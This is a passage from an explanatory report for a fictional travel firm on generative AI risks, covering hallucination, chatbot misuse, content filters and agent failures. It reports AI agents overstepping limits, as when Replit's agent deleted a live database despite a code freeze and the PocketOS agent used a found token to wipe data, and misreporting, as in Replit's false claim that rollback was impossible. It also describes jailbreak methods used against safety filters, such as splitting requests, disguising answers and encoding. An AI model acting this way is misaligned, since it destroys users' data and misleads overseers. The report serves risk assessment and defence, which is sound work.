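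Without those limits, the same 3% would be intolerable, since a single email could empty the account. It would also be intolerable for an agent that reads strangers' emails, can open the payroll folder and can write to any address. Ternwick should take away at least one of those abilities or require a person's approval before anything leaves the company. If the job can't be done either way, Ternwick should not give it to a language model.

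## What happens when the output is wrong and someone relies on it?

A generative AI system can give wrong answers even when nobody is attacking it. If Ternwick's public assistant states a cancellation rule that doesn't exist, the mistake does no harm until a customer books a holiday because of it. A company can therefore try both to make wrong answers rarer and to catch them before a person or a program acts on them.

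### Why models make things up

Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a model trained this way would produce falsehoods even if all the text were true.

Birthdays are one example. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but a person's name doesn't predict their date of birth. If the date appears in the training data once or not at all, the model cannot work it out, and 364 wrong dates look as plausible as the right one. The researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

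Their proof compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Suppose someone takes a mixture of statements, half of them true and half plausible but false, and sorts them by the probability that the model gives each one. Then:

share of false statements the model writes ≥ 2 × share sorted wrongly − (number of true statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

Here δ measures a kind of error in the model's probabilities that is normally small after pretraining. The ratio of true to false statements is also tiny for birthdays, so if the sorting goes wrong for 10% of statements, at least about 20% of what the model writes on the subject will be false. The same reasoning gives a rule of thumb. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. A small hotel's check-in time is a similar kind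 of fact.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests of AI models discourage it. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore adds a tenth of a point on average, so developers who train for high scores get models that guess. If each wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 75%. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to penalize wrong answers in this way, because adding a few hallucination tests would not outweigh all the others.

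Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and the paper places a good deal of blame on the industry's shared tests, although a developer can already choose its own scoring for training. People who rate answers during training also contribute. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

Some researchers go further and argue that hallucination can never be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof that no language model can be right about every possible input. The proof does not show how often a model will be wrong about cancellation terms. The SHS paper also points to evidence that models contain usable signals of their own uncertainty, so it is at least possible to train them to decline to answer when they are unsure.

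### Error rates in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, tests how well models recall specialist facts. The original test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. In the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 9%.

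Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate differently, as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. By that definition, Fable 5.2's 12% becomes about 57% (12 out of 21). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%. The third-lowest belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that probably knows few of the answers and declines most of the questions. A buyer who chose by hallucination rate alone might end up with an assistant that avoids errors by rarely answering.

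Models score quite differently on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The tasks come in groups of four close variants, and on average these five models would get all four variants right four times each in an estimated 85.8% of groups.

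If mistakes were random, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 tries right only about 61% of the time. The mistakes must therefore cluster on certain tasks, which a company can find by testing and then give to a person. The researchers kept only tasks that at least one earlier model had failed, so a model should do better on ordinary easy questions. People working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right.

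| Task | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling specialist facts | Claude Fable 5.2 | About 12% of all questions answered wrongly |
| Recalling specialist facts | Gemini 4 Carbon | Wrong answers to 4% of the questions it did not get right |
| OpenAI's own hallucination test | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% |
| Simple tasks, one try | Average of the best models | 2% to 4% wrong |
| Simple tasks, four wordings with four tries each | Average of the best models | At least one mistake in 14.2% of groups |

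Even one model can have several hallucination rates on the same test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra listed the rate as 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again in just over a day. OpenAI attributed such changes to differences between test runs and settings. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the model's safety report omitted even the number of questions in the test.

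Stanford's 2026 AI Index reported rates from 22% to 94% across 26 earlier models, according to *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026). None of these figures predicts how often Ternwick's assistant will misstate a cancellation rule. Ternwick can only estimate that by testing its own system on a few hundred real customer questions and marking the answers.

### An airline answers for its chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot's answer, customers could travel first and claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued. But Air Canada did not accept claims after travel. It refused to refund the difference, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

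In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's small claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. It found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and because Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money as a result.

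Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule, but this did not excuse the airline because customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another.

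The case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. It was a small claim, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so the answer may not have come from a language model. The airline also relied on its contract terms without submitting them as evidence. A company with a clear, well-placed disclaimer might do better, though Ternwick would be unwise to count on that.

### A consultancy returns part of its fee

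In 2025, Deloitte Australia delivered a report on the welfare compliance system to the Australian government under a contract worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a Sydney academic, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the firm had used a GPT-4o model. It also repaid the last instalment of its fee, reportedly a little under A$98,000. The government department said the findings and recommendations still stood.

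No court ruled on the matter. Deloitte bore the cost because it had sold the report as its own expert work, and a client who pays for expertise expects the firm to have checked the references. The following June, Hale (2026) reported in TechRadar that KPMG, another of the largest firms, had published a report on AI that also contained many hallucinations.

### Lawyers who cited cases that did not exist

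Courts have produced the best record of hallucinations that somebody relied on. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, had counted 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). His *AI Hallucination Cases* is mostly limited to cases in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. Most involve people without a lawyer, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

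The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. In 2023, the claimant's lawyers filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned them, they stood by the decisions and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He punished them more for failing to check the decisions and then defending them than for the original mistake.

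Later penalties follow the same principle that whoever files a document is responsible for its contents. One judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course, saying that ignorance of AI's risks "is no longer an excuse", according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case in which opposing lawyers complained that a brief contained invented quotations. The lawyer responsible filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases in place. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally but did not penalize his firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. Brinsa adds that the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, so lack of awareness is unlikely to explain the error.

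New cases in Charlotin's database fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and does not consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts. The latest figures could still rise as he finds more decisions, and his count includes only mistakes that somebody noticed. *A Typology of Typos* (Sobel, Liu and Park, 2026) searched millions of filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in invalid citations. One reason it gives is that people often make citation errors too, which makes it hard to tell an invented case from an ordinary mistake.

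The model's provider paid nothing in any of these cases. Mark Walters, an American radio host, did sue OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely described him as an embezzler, but a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025. OpenAI had warned users about errors, and the journalist who received the answer had not believed it.

### When software acts on the output

A program normally carries on when it receives a strange answer that might make a person stop and think. OWASP calls this weakness improper output handling. Suppose Ternwick's staff chatbot turns employees' questions into database commands. Someone asks how many May bookings were cancelled, and the model writes a command that deletes those bookings instead of counting them. If the software runs every command it receives without checking it, it will delete the records.

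The remedy is to treat a model's output like text typed by a stranger. Ternwick can give the chatbot a database account that can read records but not change them. If the public assistant's answers appear on a web page, the site should display any code in them as plain text so that a customer's browser does not run it. A program that expects a refund amount should accept a number within set limits and reject anything else. These old measures work whether the bad output came from a hallucination or an attack.

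Code written by a model also needs checking. In 2025, the security company Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks, each with a safe and an unsafe solution. In 45% of cases, the code contained a known kind of security flaw. Veracode sells software that finds such flaws, and newer models may do better. But unsafe code often runs without errors, so a developer who only tests whether a booking form works will not notice that it also lets strangers read the bookings.

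Models also invent the names of packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that programmers download from public libraries. Joseph Spracklen and colleagues collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models for a study published in 2025. About 5% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with nearly 22% of those that open models recommended. When the researchers repeated a set of prompts that had produced invented names, 43% of those names appeared in all ten attempts. An attacker can therefore find out which names a model tends to invent and publish malicious code under one of them.

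In December 2023, the researcher Bar Lanyado registered one such name with a harmless, empty package, and people downloaded it more than 30,000 times in three months. Checking that a package exists doesn't protect developers once somebody has created it. Ternwick's developers should install only from a list of packages that a person has approved.

### Answering from documents and checking the citations

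Retrieval gives the model a source to answer from, so it depends less on what it learned in training. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested this with about 200 legal questions. Commercial legal research tools that used retrieval hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, depending on the tool, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. Retrieval evidently helped, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites the tools' results as evidence that such tools still hallucinate. The tests date from 2024, and today's tools are probably better.

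*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports that an earlier study found rates of 58% to 88% for general chatbots on questions about American federal cases. The two studies used different questions, so the gap between their results does not measure the effect of retrieval.

Retrieval can go wrong because the search fetches the wrong passage, the model misreports the right one, or the document is out of date. If Ternwick's files contain its 2023 booking terms as well as the current ones, the assistant can quote the old terms word for word and still mislead the customer. Someone has to be responsible for each document and delete the old versions, which probably improves accuracy more than changing the model would.

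Software can cheaply check whether a cited source exists and whether a quotation appears in it. Hicks's employer, the Free Law Project, offers free tools that compare citations with real court records. Few organisations seem to run such checks routinely, even where accuracy is supposed to matter most. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 invented references. Preprint sites and journals had caught only a fraction of them.

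Checking whether a source supports a claim is much harder than checking whether the source exists. The cases in *Leiske v. Kidd* were real, so they would have passed an existence check. A second model can compare the claim with the source, but it will also make mistakes, so for anything important a person has to check the document.

### Declining when unsure

A system that declines doubtful questions gives fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. In Magesh and colleagues' study, two tools had nearly the same hallucination rate, about 17%. One gave accurate, complete answers to 65% of the questions. The other did so for only about 20%, because it often declined or answered incompletely.

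A more accurate model is not necessarily more cautious. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the test questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Fable 5. But the newer model also attempted more of the questions it did not know, and by the firm's figures it was wrong on about 24% of all questions, compared with 22% for Fable 5.

Which model is better depends on what happens after a refusal. If Ternwick's assistant can pass a doubtful question to a clerk who replies within the hour, declining does little harm. It does more harm at night when a customer is stuck at an airport, though a wrong answer about the last flight home could still be worse. Ternwick can also make the assistant decline by rule, for instance whenever retrieval finds no relevant document, which is more dependable than using the model's own estimate of its confidence.

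### Reviewers who trust the machine too much

Companies often promise that a person checks everything, but people check less well when a machine has already given them an answer, which psychologists call automation bias. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced ones, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

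Office workers show a similar effect. Also in 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of those who worked alone found the right answer, compared with 70% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who used it after a short training session. Both experiments used unusually many wrong suggestions. When a system is wrong 2% of the time, a reviewer sees on average 49 good answers for each bad one, and may well have stopped reading closely by the time the bad one appears.

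Review works better if the reviewer has something to compare the answer with. Ternwick's software can show the relevant booking term beside each draft letter. For a costly decision, the clerk can look up the rule before seeing the draft. Ternwick can also test the review by slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### Are 60 errors acceptable?

Suppose the staff chatbot drafts 10,000 letters a year and 2% of them, or 200, contain a mistake. If reviewers catch 70% of those, 60 wrong letters still reach customers. Whether Ternwick can accept that depends on what the mistakes are.

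| Mistake | Letters | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong breakfast hours and the like | 50 | £5 | £250 |
| A refund promise that Ternwick has to honour | 9 | £300 | £2,700 |
| Wrong passport rules, so the customer cannot travel | 1 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| All | 60 | | £7,950 |

Without any review, 200 mistakes in the same mix would cost £26,500. If each letter takes a minute to check and a clerk's time costs £20 an hour, the review costs about £3,300 and saves £18,550, so it is worth doing. A single letter accounts for well over half of the remaining cost in the table, so letters on that subject deserve more checking. If 300 of the letters mention passports or visas, a clerk could spend five minutes comparing each with the government's own page, for about £500 in all. Leaving the subject out of the letters and sending customers a link to that page would cost even less.

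The 70% may be wrong. If the reviewers trust the chatbot as much as the inexperienced radiologists trusted their suggestions, and catch only 20% of the errors, 160 wrong letters will go out. Even if Ternwick tests the reviewers by planting 50 errors and they find 35, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%, which would leave between 38 and 88 wrong letters. A second reviewer would probably catch less than 70% of what the first one missed, because the same convincing mistakes tend to get past both.

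Ternwick should also compare the result with what its clerks did before it used AI. If they sent out 100 wrong letters a year, 60 is an improvement, provided the new mistakes are no more serious.

The public assistant needs a separate calculation because customers read its answers before staff can check them. At the same error rate, all 200 wrong answers in 10,000 would reach customers, and staff could only check a sample afterwards and correct the errors they found. For some questions, no average error rate is low enough. For example, if a customer with a severe nut allergy asks whether the hotel's meals are safe, the assistant should give her only the hotel's telephone number.

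## How do people misuse a company's system or what it produces?

Some customers use a company's public assistant for things it wasn't meant to do, often for fun. Others try to get it to produce harmful or unlawful material. Employees and outsiders also use generated documents, pictures and voices to deceive people, and a company can be a victim even if its own system produced none of them.

### A car for a dollar and a rude poem

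In December 2023, a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, had a ChatGPT-based assistant on its website. Chris Bakke, a technology executive, got it to accept whatever a customer proposed, then offered one dollar for a large new SUV. The assistant replied that the deal was legally binding. Other visitors had it write computer code at the dealership's expense. The dealership took the assistant down, and Bakke never got the car. A court would probably not have enforced the sale, because Bakke plainly knew the offer wasn't serious, whereas Air Canada's customer had reasonably relied on what he read.

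A month later, Ashley Beauchamp, a London musician, tried to find a parcel using the delivery firm DPD's chatbot. It could not trace the parcel or connect him to a person, so he amused himself by getting it to swear and write a poem about how useless DPD was. His screenshots drew hundreds of thousands of views within a day. DPD blamed a system update and switched off the AI part of the chatbot.

### Unlawful pictures

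From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in ordinary photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, X restricted the editing of pictures of real people, and Arizona opened an investigation (Arizona Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Investigation into X's AI Chatbot*). The main failure was in how the service worked, because many users got these images without any special wording to bypass safeguards.

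### Generated receipts and voices

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, suspected fraud when he received an email about a secret transaction. His doubts eased after a video call that seemed to include the finance chief and several colleagues, all of whom criminals had faked. He made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about $25 million, before checking with head office.

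Later that year, a Ferrari executive took a call from someone who sounded just like the company's chief executive. The executive asked which book the chief executive had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

Fake receipts involve smaller sums but take almost no effort. AppZen, which sells software for checking expenses, told the Financial Times that AI-generated receipts made up about 14% of the fraudulent documents it found in September 2025, compared with none a year earlier. AppZen may have missed some fakes in the earlier year.

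Filters on Ternwick's own chatbot cannot stop this kind of fraud, because an employee who wants a fake hotel invoice can use another tool. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that since 2 December 2026 an EU rule has required providers of older generative systems, as well as newer ones, to put a machine-readable mark on their output. Checking for these marks will catch careless fraudsters, but photographing the screen may remove them, and some providers will ignore the rule.

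It is safer to check a claim against something the claimant doesn't control. Ternwick can match a receipt to the card payment, ask the hotel about a complaint, and ring a manager back on the number in the company directory before paying anyone.

### Running up the bill

A deployer usually pays its provider for each token, so anyone who can use a public assistant can spend the deployer's money. In 2023 a student published GPT4Free, a program that gave people free access to OpenAI's GPT-4 by sending their requests through the websites of other companies, which paid for the answers. OWASP's list of risks covers such cases under "unbounded consumption".

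Suppose each answer from Ternwick's assistant costs the company 2p, and a script sends five questions a second. That is 432,000 questions a day, which would cost Ternwick £8,640. If the software limits each account to 30 questions an hour, one account can cost at most £14.40 a day. Somebody with 100 accounts could still cost Ternwick £1,440 a day, so the company also needs a limit on total spending.

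However, the same person can use up a total limit and close the assistant to everyone else. A warning before the limit is reached gives staff time to block the accounts responsible, and ordinary help pages can replace the assistant if staff don't block them in time. Ternwick should also check whether its provider's spending limit stops requests or only triggers an email.

### Why a model's refusals have gaps

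Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on many examples of requests it should decline, which makes refusal likely but not certain. In 2023 Alexander Wei and colleagues gave two reasons why jailbreaks get past this training. First, developers also train models to follow instructions, and some wordings make the tendency to comply stronger than the tendency to refuse. Second, models can handle far more languages, formats and styles than the refusal examples cover, so a model may answer an unusually worded request that it would refuse in plain English.

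Disguising a request to get past a model's safeguards, known as jailbreaking, can make the answer worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions. It answered 74% correctly under normal conditions, but 49% with one jailbreak method and 32% with another. The difference between the two methods suggests that attackers can find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

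Refusal training also does little to prevent cases like Chevrolet's and DPD's. A model trained not to help with weapons won't necessarily refuse to write a rude poem or agree to a bad deal.

### How developers build a filter

A list of forbidden words is easy to get round, and it would also block a Ternwick customer who asks whether she can pack a hunting knife. Developers therefore train a second model to judge the text. Anthropic describes a method that works roughly as follows:

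1. People write rules in ordinary language. For example, the model may help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons.
2. A language model uses the rules to write many examples of acceptable and unacceptable text.
3. Developers train the filter on these examples, so that it gives new text a score for how likely it is to be harmful.
4. They choose a threshold, and software blocks anything that scores above it.

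Anthropic's 2025 version had one filter for requests and another for answers. Testers got past them by splitting a request into innocent-looking pieces, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to the answer filter, which had no access to the question. The company then built a single filter that checks the answer alongside the question while the model is still writing.

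The new filter needed more compute, so Anthropic added a lightweight first check called a probe, a small calculation on numbers that the main model already produces as it writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the new filter, and the two scores together determine whether the exchange is blocked.

### What the best filters achieve

The 2025 version cut the success rate of test attacks from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that it also increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%. For the 2026 version, Anthropic reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless requests and about 1% more computing.

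Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs by paying people to attack them with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack method as a serious flaw if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Serious flaws found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
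| Separate filters for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| A cheaper filter, then a better one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| A probe, then a filter | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The cost saving is large and convincing, but the other improvements are less certain. Anthropic advertises an 87% fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the older figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 refusals. In the table, refusals fall by about a third from the first design to the last, and both designs in between refused less often than the last.

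The last design also had fewer attempts against it. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal about 3.7 serious flaws on average, with a 12% chance of revealing one or none. Experts outside the paid contest found a jailbreak for the third design that worked across the forbidden questions, though they needed automated tools and considerable effort. All the researchers work at Anthropic.

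These filters look for one narrow and extreme kind of harm, and filters that cover many kinds seem to make more mistakes. *PGuard* (2026), which describes a filter published in November, reports that its versions blocked between 3.7% and 5.1% of ordinary text requests. If Ternwick's customers send 1,000 harmless questions a day, such a filter would block roughly 40 to 50 of them, compared with one every two days at Anthropic's rate.

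Filters also differ a good deal. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 of them and found that some, including Google's ShieldGemma series, wrongly blocked harmless text at a much higher rate than they missed harmful text. A buyer should therefore ask for both error rates. Putting a request into code made it harder for the filters to detect.

The delay from filtering need not be a problem. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), the typical check took 0.019 to 0.025 seconds. A filter that writes out its reasoning first is far slower. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that one such filter took about ten seconds per verdict, while a simpler filter took 0.07 seconds and judged answers more accurately.

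### Plainer safeguards

Ternwick's public assistant only needs to talk about travel, so it can turn away most misuse by rejecting off-topic messages, without having to recognise harm. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes this approach at the Protein Data Bank, a scientific archive. A small model first decides whether a message to the help desk is on topic, and the system declines sales pitches, job applications and spam before retrieving any information.

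This check can fail too, because a user can disguise an unrelated question as part of the assistant's job. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested such disguises and, according to its subtitle, language models "almost always" answer questions outside their role. Newer models may do better, but Ternwick should test this itself. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends testing for any advice outside a system's declared purpose, even if the advice is correct. For Ternwick, a test question might be about taking malaria tablets during pregnancy.

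Limiting what the assistant can do helps against misuse, as it does against planted instructions. If only the booking software can set a price and confirm a sale, a customer who persuades the assistant to offer a one-dollar holiday can screenshot the offer but can't book at that price. The website should say that a price is final only when it appears in the booking confirmation. Requiring customers to log in before a long conversation makes spending limits harder to evade and lets Ternwick suspend the accounts of people who misuse the assistant.

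Staff can use the logs that can reveal planted instructions to spot repeated abuse too, but these logs hold personal data and need a deletion date. People also need a way to report a harmful answer and to reach a person. Beauchamp began playing with DPD's chatbot only after it failed to help him. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that hands people over to a specialist telephone team if they show signs of vulnerability or want to stop chatting. Its developers test its filters on thousands of attacks and harmless messages.

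Nobody seems to have published a comparison of these measures with filters on the same system, but for a travel assistant they probably prevent more damage than filters, for less money. A general chatbot or an image generator has no narrow purpose to enforce, so its safety depends much more on refusal training and filters, and therefore on the provider.

### What the lawsuits against OpenAI allege

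On 14 October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also allege that users can easily bypass some of ChatGPT's safeguards and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent.

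Florida sued OpenAI in June. It seeks civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land, and an order to stop the company from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe.

OpenAI disputes how these allegations portray it. It says that "no system can be perfect" and that it has built protections many competitors lack, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). All the incidents may predate the version for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), but the states doubt that the current product is any safer.

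The states are suing a provider over its own product, so the cases will not determine what a deployer owes its customers. But the states rely heavily on consumer-protection law, which also covers Ternwick's advertising. EPIC, an American privacy group, says, "No law has an AI exemption." If Ternwick calls its assistant safe for children, it needs test results to support the claim.

### What the EU ban requires

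The EU's ban on "nudification" took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that national market surveillance authorities enforce the ban. *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU just after the ban began. At first, the ban may change the conduct of established companies more than that of obscure websites.

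The law places different duties on providers and deployers. A provider may not offer a system intended to make such material. It also may not offer a system that foreseeably produces the material without significant technical modification, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system in order to make the material. The introduction to the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds that a deployer doesn't break the ban by producing the material accidentally, or by lawfully using a system whose provider neglected its safeguards. If Ternwick makes brochures with a vendor's image tool and the tool unexpectedly produces a nude, Ternwick has not broken this ban.

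If Ternwick builds a feature that shows customers themselves on a beach, it becomes a provider under the EU's AI Act. A provider is a company that develops an AI system and offers it under its own name, even if another firm made the model. The ban allows pictures in swimwear because they reveal no intimate parts. But if customers could easily get the feature to remove the swimwear, Ternwick would need safeguards such as filters, usage limits, abuse detection and a way to report pictures. The law calls for safeguards that match the state of the art and "demonstrably" reduce misuse, so a vendor's assurance that its model refuses such requests would not be enough without test results.

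## What goes wrong when an agent acts without being attacked?

An agent can delete a company's records or spend its money even when no planted text misleads it. These failures often start with a small misunderstanding.

### From a misunderstanding to a payment

Suppose an airline cancels its morning flight to Lisbon, and a Ternwick manager tells the refund agent to refund everyone on the cancelled flight. The agent works in a loop:

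1. The model writes a plan, which is to find the bookings, refund each one and email the customers.
2. It writes a command to search for that day's bookings to Lisbon, and ordinary software runs the search.
3. The software adds the results to the prompt. They list 40 bookings, 22 for the cancelled flight and 18 for an evening flight that will leave as normal.
4. The model overlooks the difference in departure times and writes 40 refund commands. After each one, the software adds "refund successful" to the prompt.

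The agent doesn't correct the mistake by reading the results, because "refund successful" means only that the money went out, whether or not Ternwick owed it. The agent then emails 18 people to say their flight is cancelled.

An agent can also misread the result of a command. The software engineer Vanlightly cites a case from July 2025 in which Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, destroyed the files of a user who was trying it out. A command to create a new folder had failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed, and each file it tried to move there overwrote the one before.

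### How errors build up over many steps

Probabilities compound over the steps of a single task, as they do over repeated tries. If an agent takes 50 independent steps that are each 99% reliable, the chance that all of them go right is 0.99^50, or about 61%.

| Reliability of each step | No error in 10 steps | No error in 50 steps | No error in 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Under 0.01% |
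| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

To get through 50 steps without an error 99% of the time, an agent would need steps that are 99.98% reliable.

Real agents often do better than this because they can correct mistakes. If a search fails with an error message, the model can try a different search. If an agent makes an error in 1% of steps but corrects nine in ten of those errors, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error. Its chance of finishing 50 steps without a lasting error then rises from 61% to 95%.

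Some errors produce no message, though, and nobody can recall a sent email. Each step also depends on earlier ones, so one wrong assumption in the plan can spoil everything that follows, as it did for the 18 Lisbon customers. An attempted repair can do more damage than the original error. A small company called PocketOS lost its database this way in 2026.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs from plain-language requests. Replit hosted both the app and its database, and he had been working with the agent for nine days, according to the University of Alicante blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The agent could change the live data, which included records on more than 1,200 executives.

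Lemkin had announced a code freeze and told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The agent deleted the live database anyway. The freeze existed only as text in the prompt, and no software enforced it.

Tom's Hardware reports that when Lemkin pressed the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had "made a catastrophic error in judgment" and "panicked". It also told him that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved version, was impossible. But Lemkin wrote, in posts that LatestLY reproduces, that the rollback did work. The Stack points out that Replit's guide already said a rollback covered database changes. If Lemkin had trusted the agent's answer, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

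Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable. According to Fortune (2025), the company began automatically separating test databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and developed a mode in which the agent can plan changes but not make them.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026 it lost its live database and recent backups in nine seconds. The agent involved was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. (Some reports give the date as the 25th, but the founder wrote "yesterday" in a post on the 25th.)

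Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when it found a mismatch in its login details. Without asking, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the agent used a token it had found, and that PocketOS had not realised the token allowed such a deletion.

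Railway's system accepted the command without asking for confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the live data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. PocketOS had separated its test system from its live one, which Replit's customers could not easily do in 2025, but the separation did not protect the live system because the same token worked on both.

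In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane published what he called the agent's written confession, a list of the safety rules it had broken. The Verge advises caution about details that come from the chatbot. A model generates an account of its past actions the same way it generates any other text, so a fluent confession is poor evidence of why something happened.

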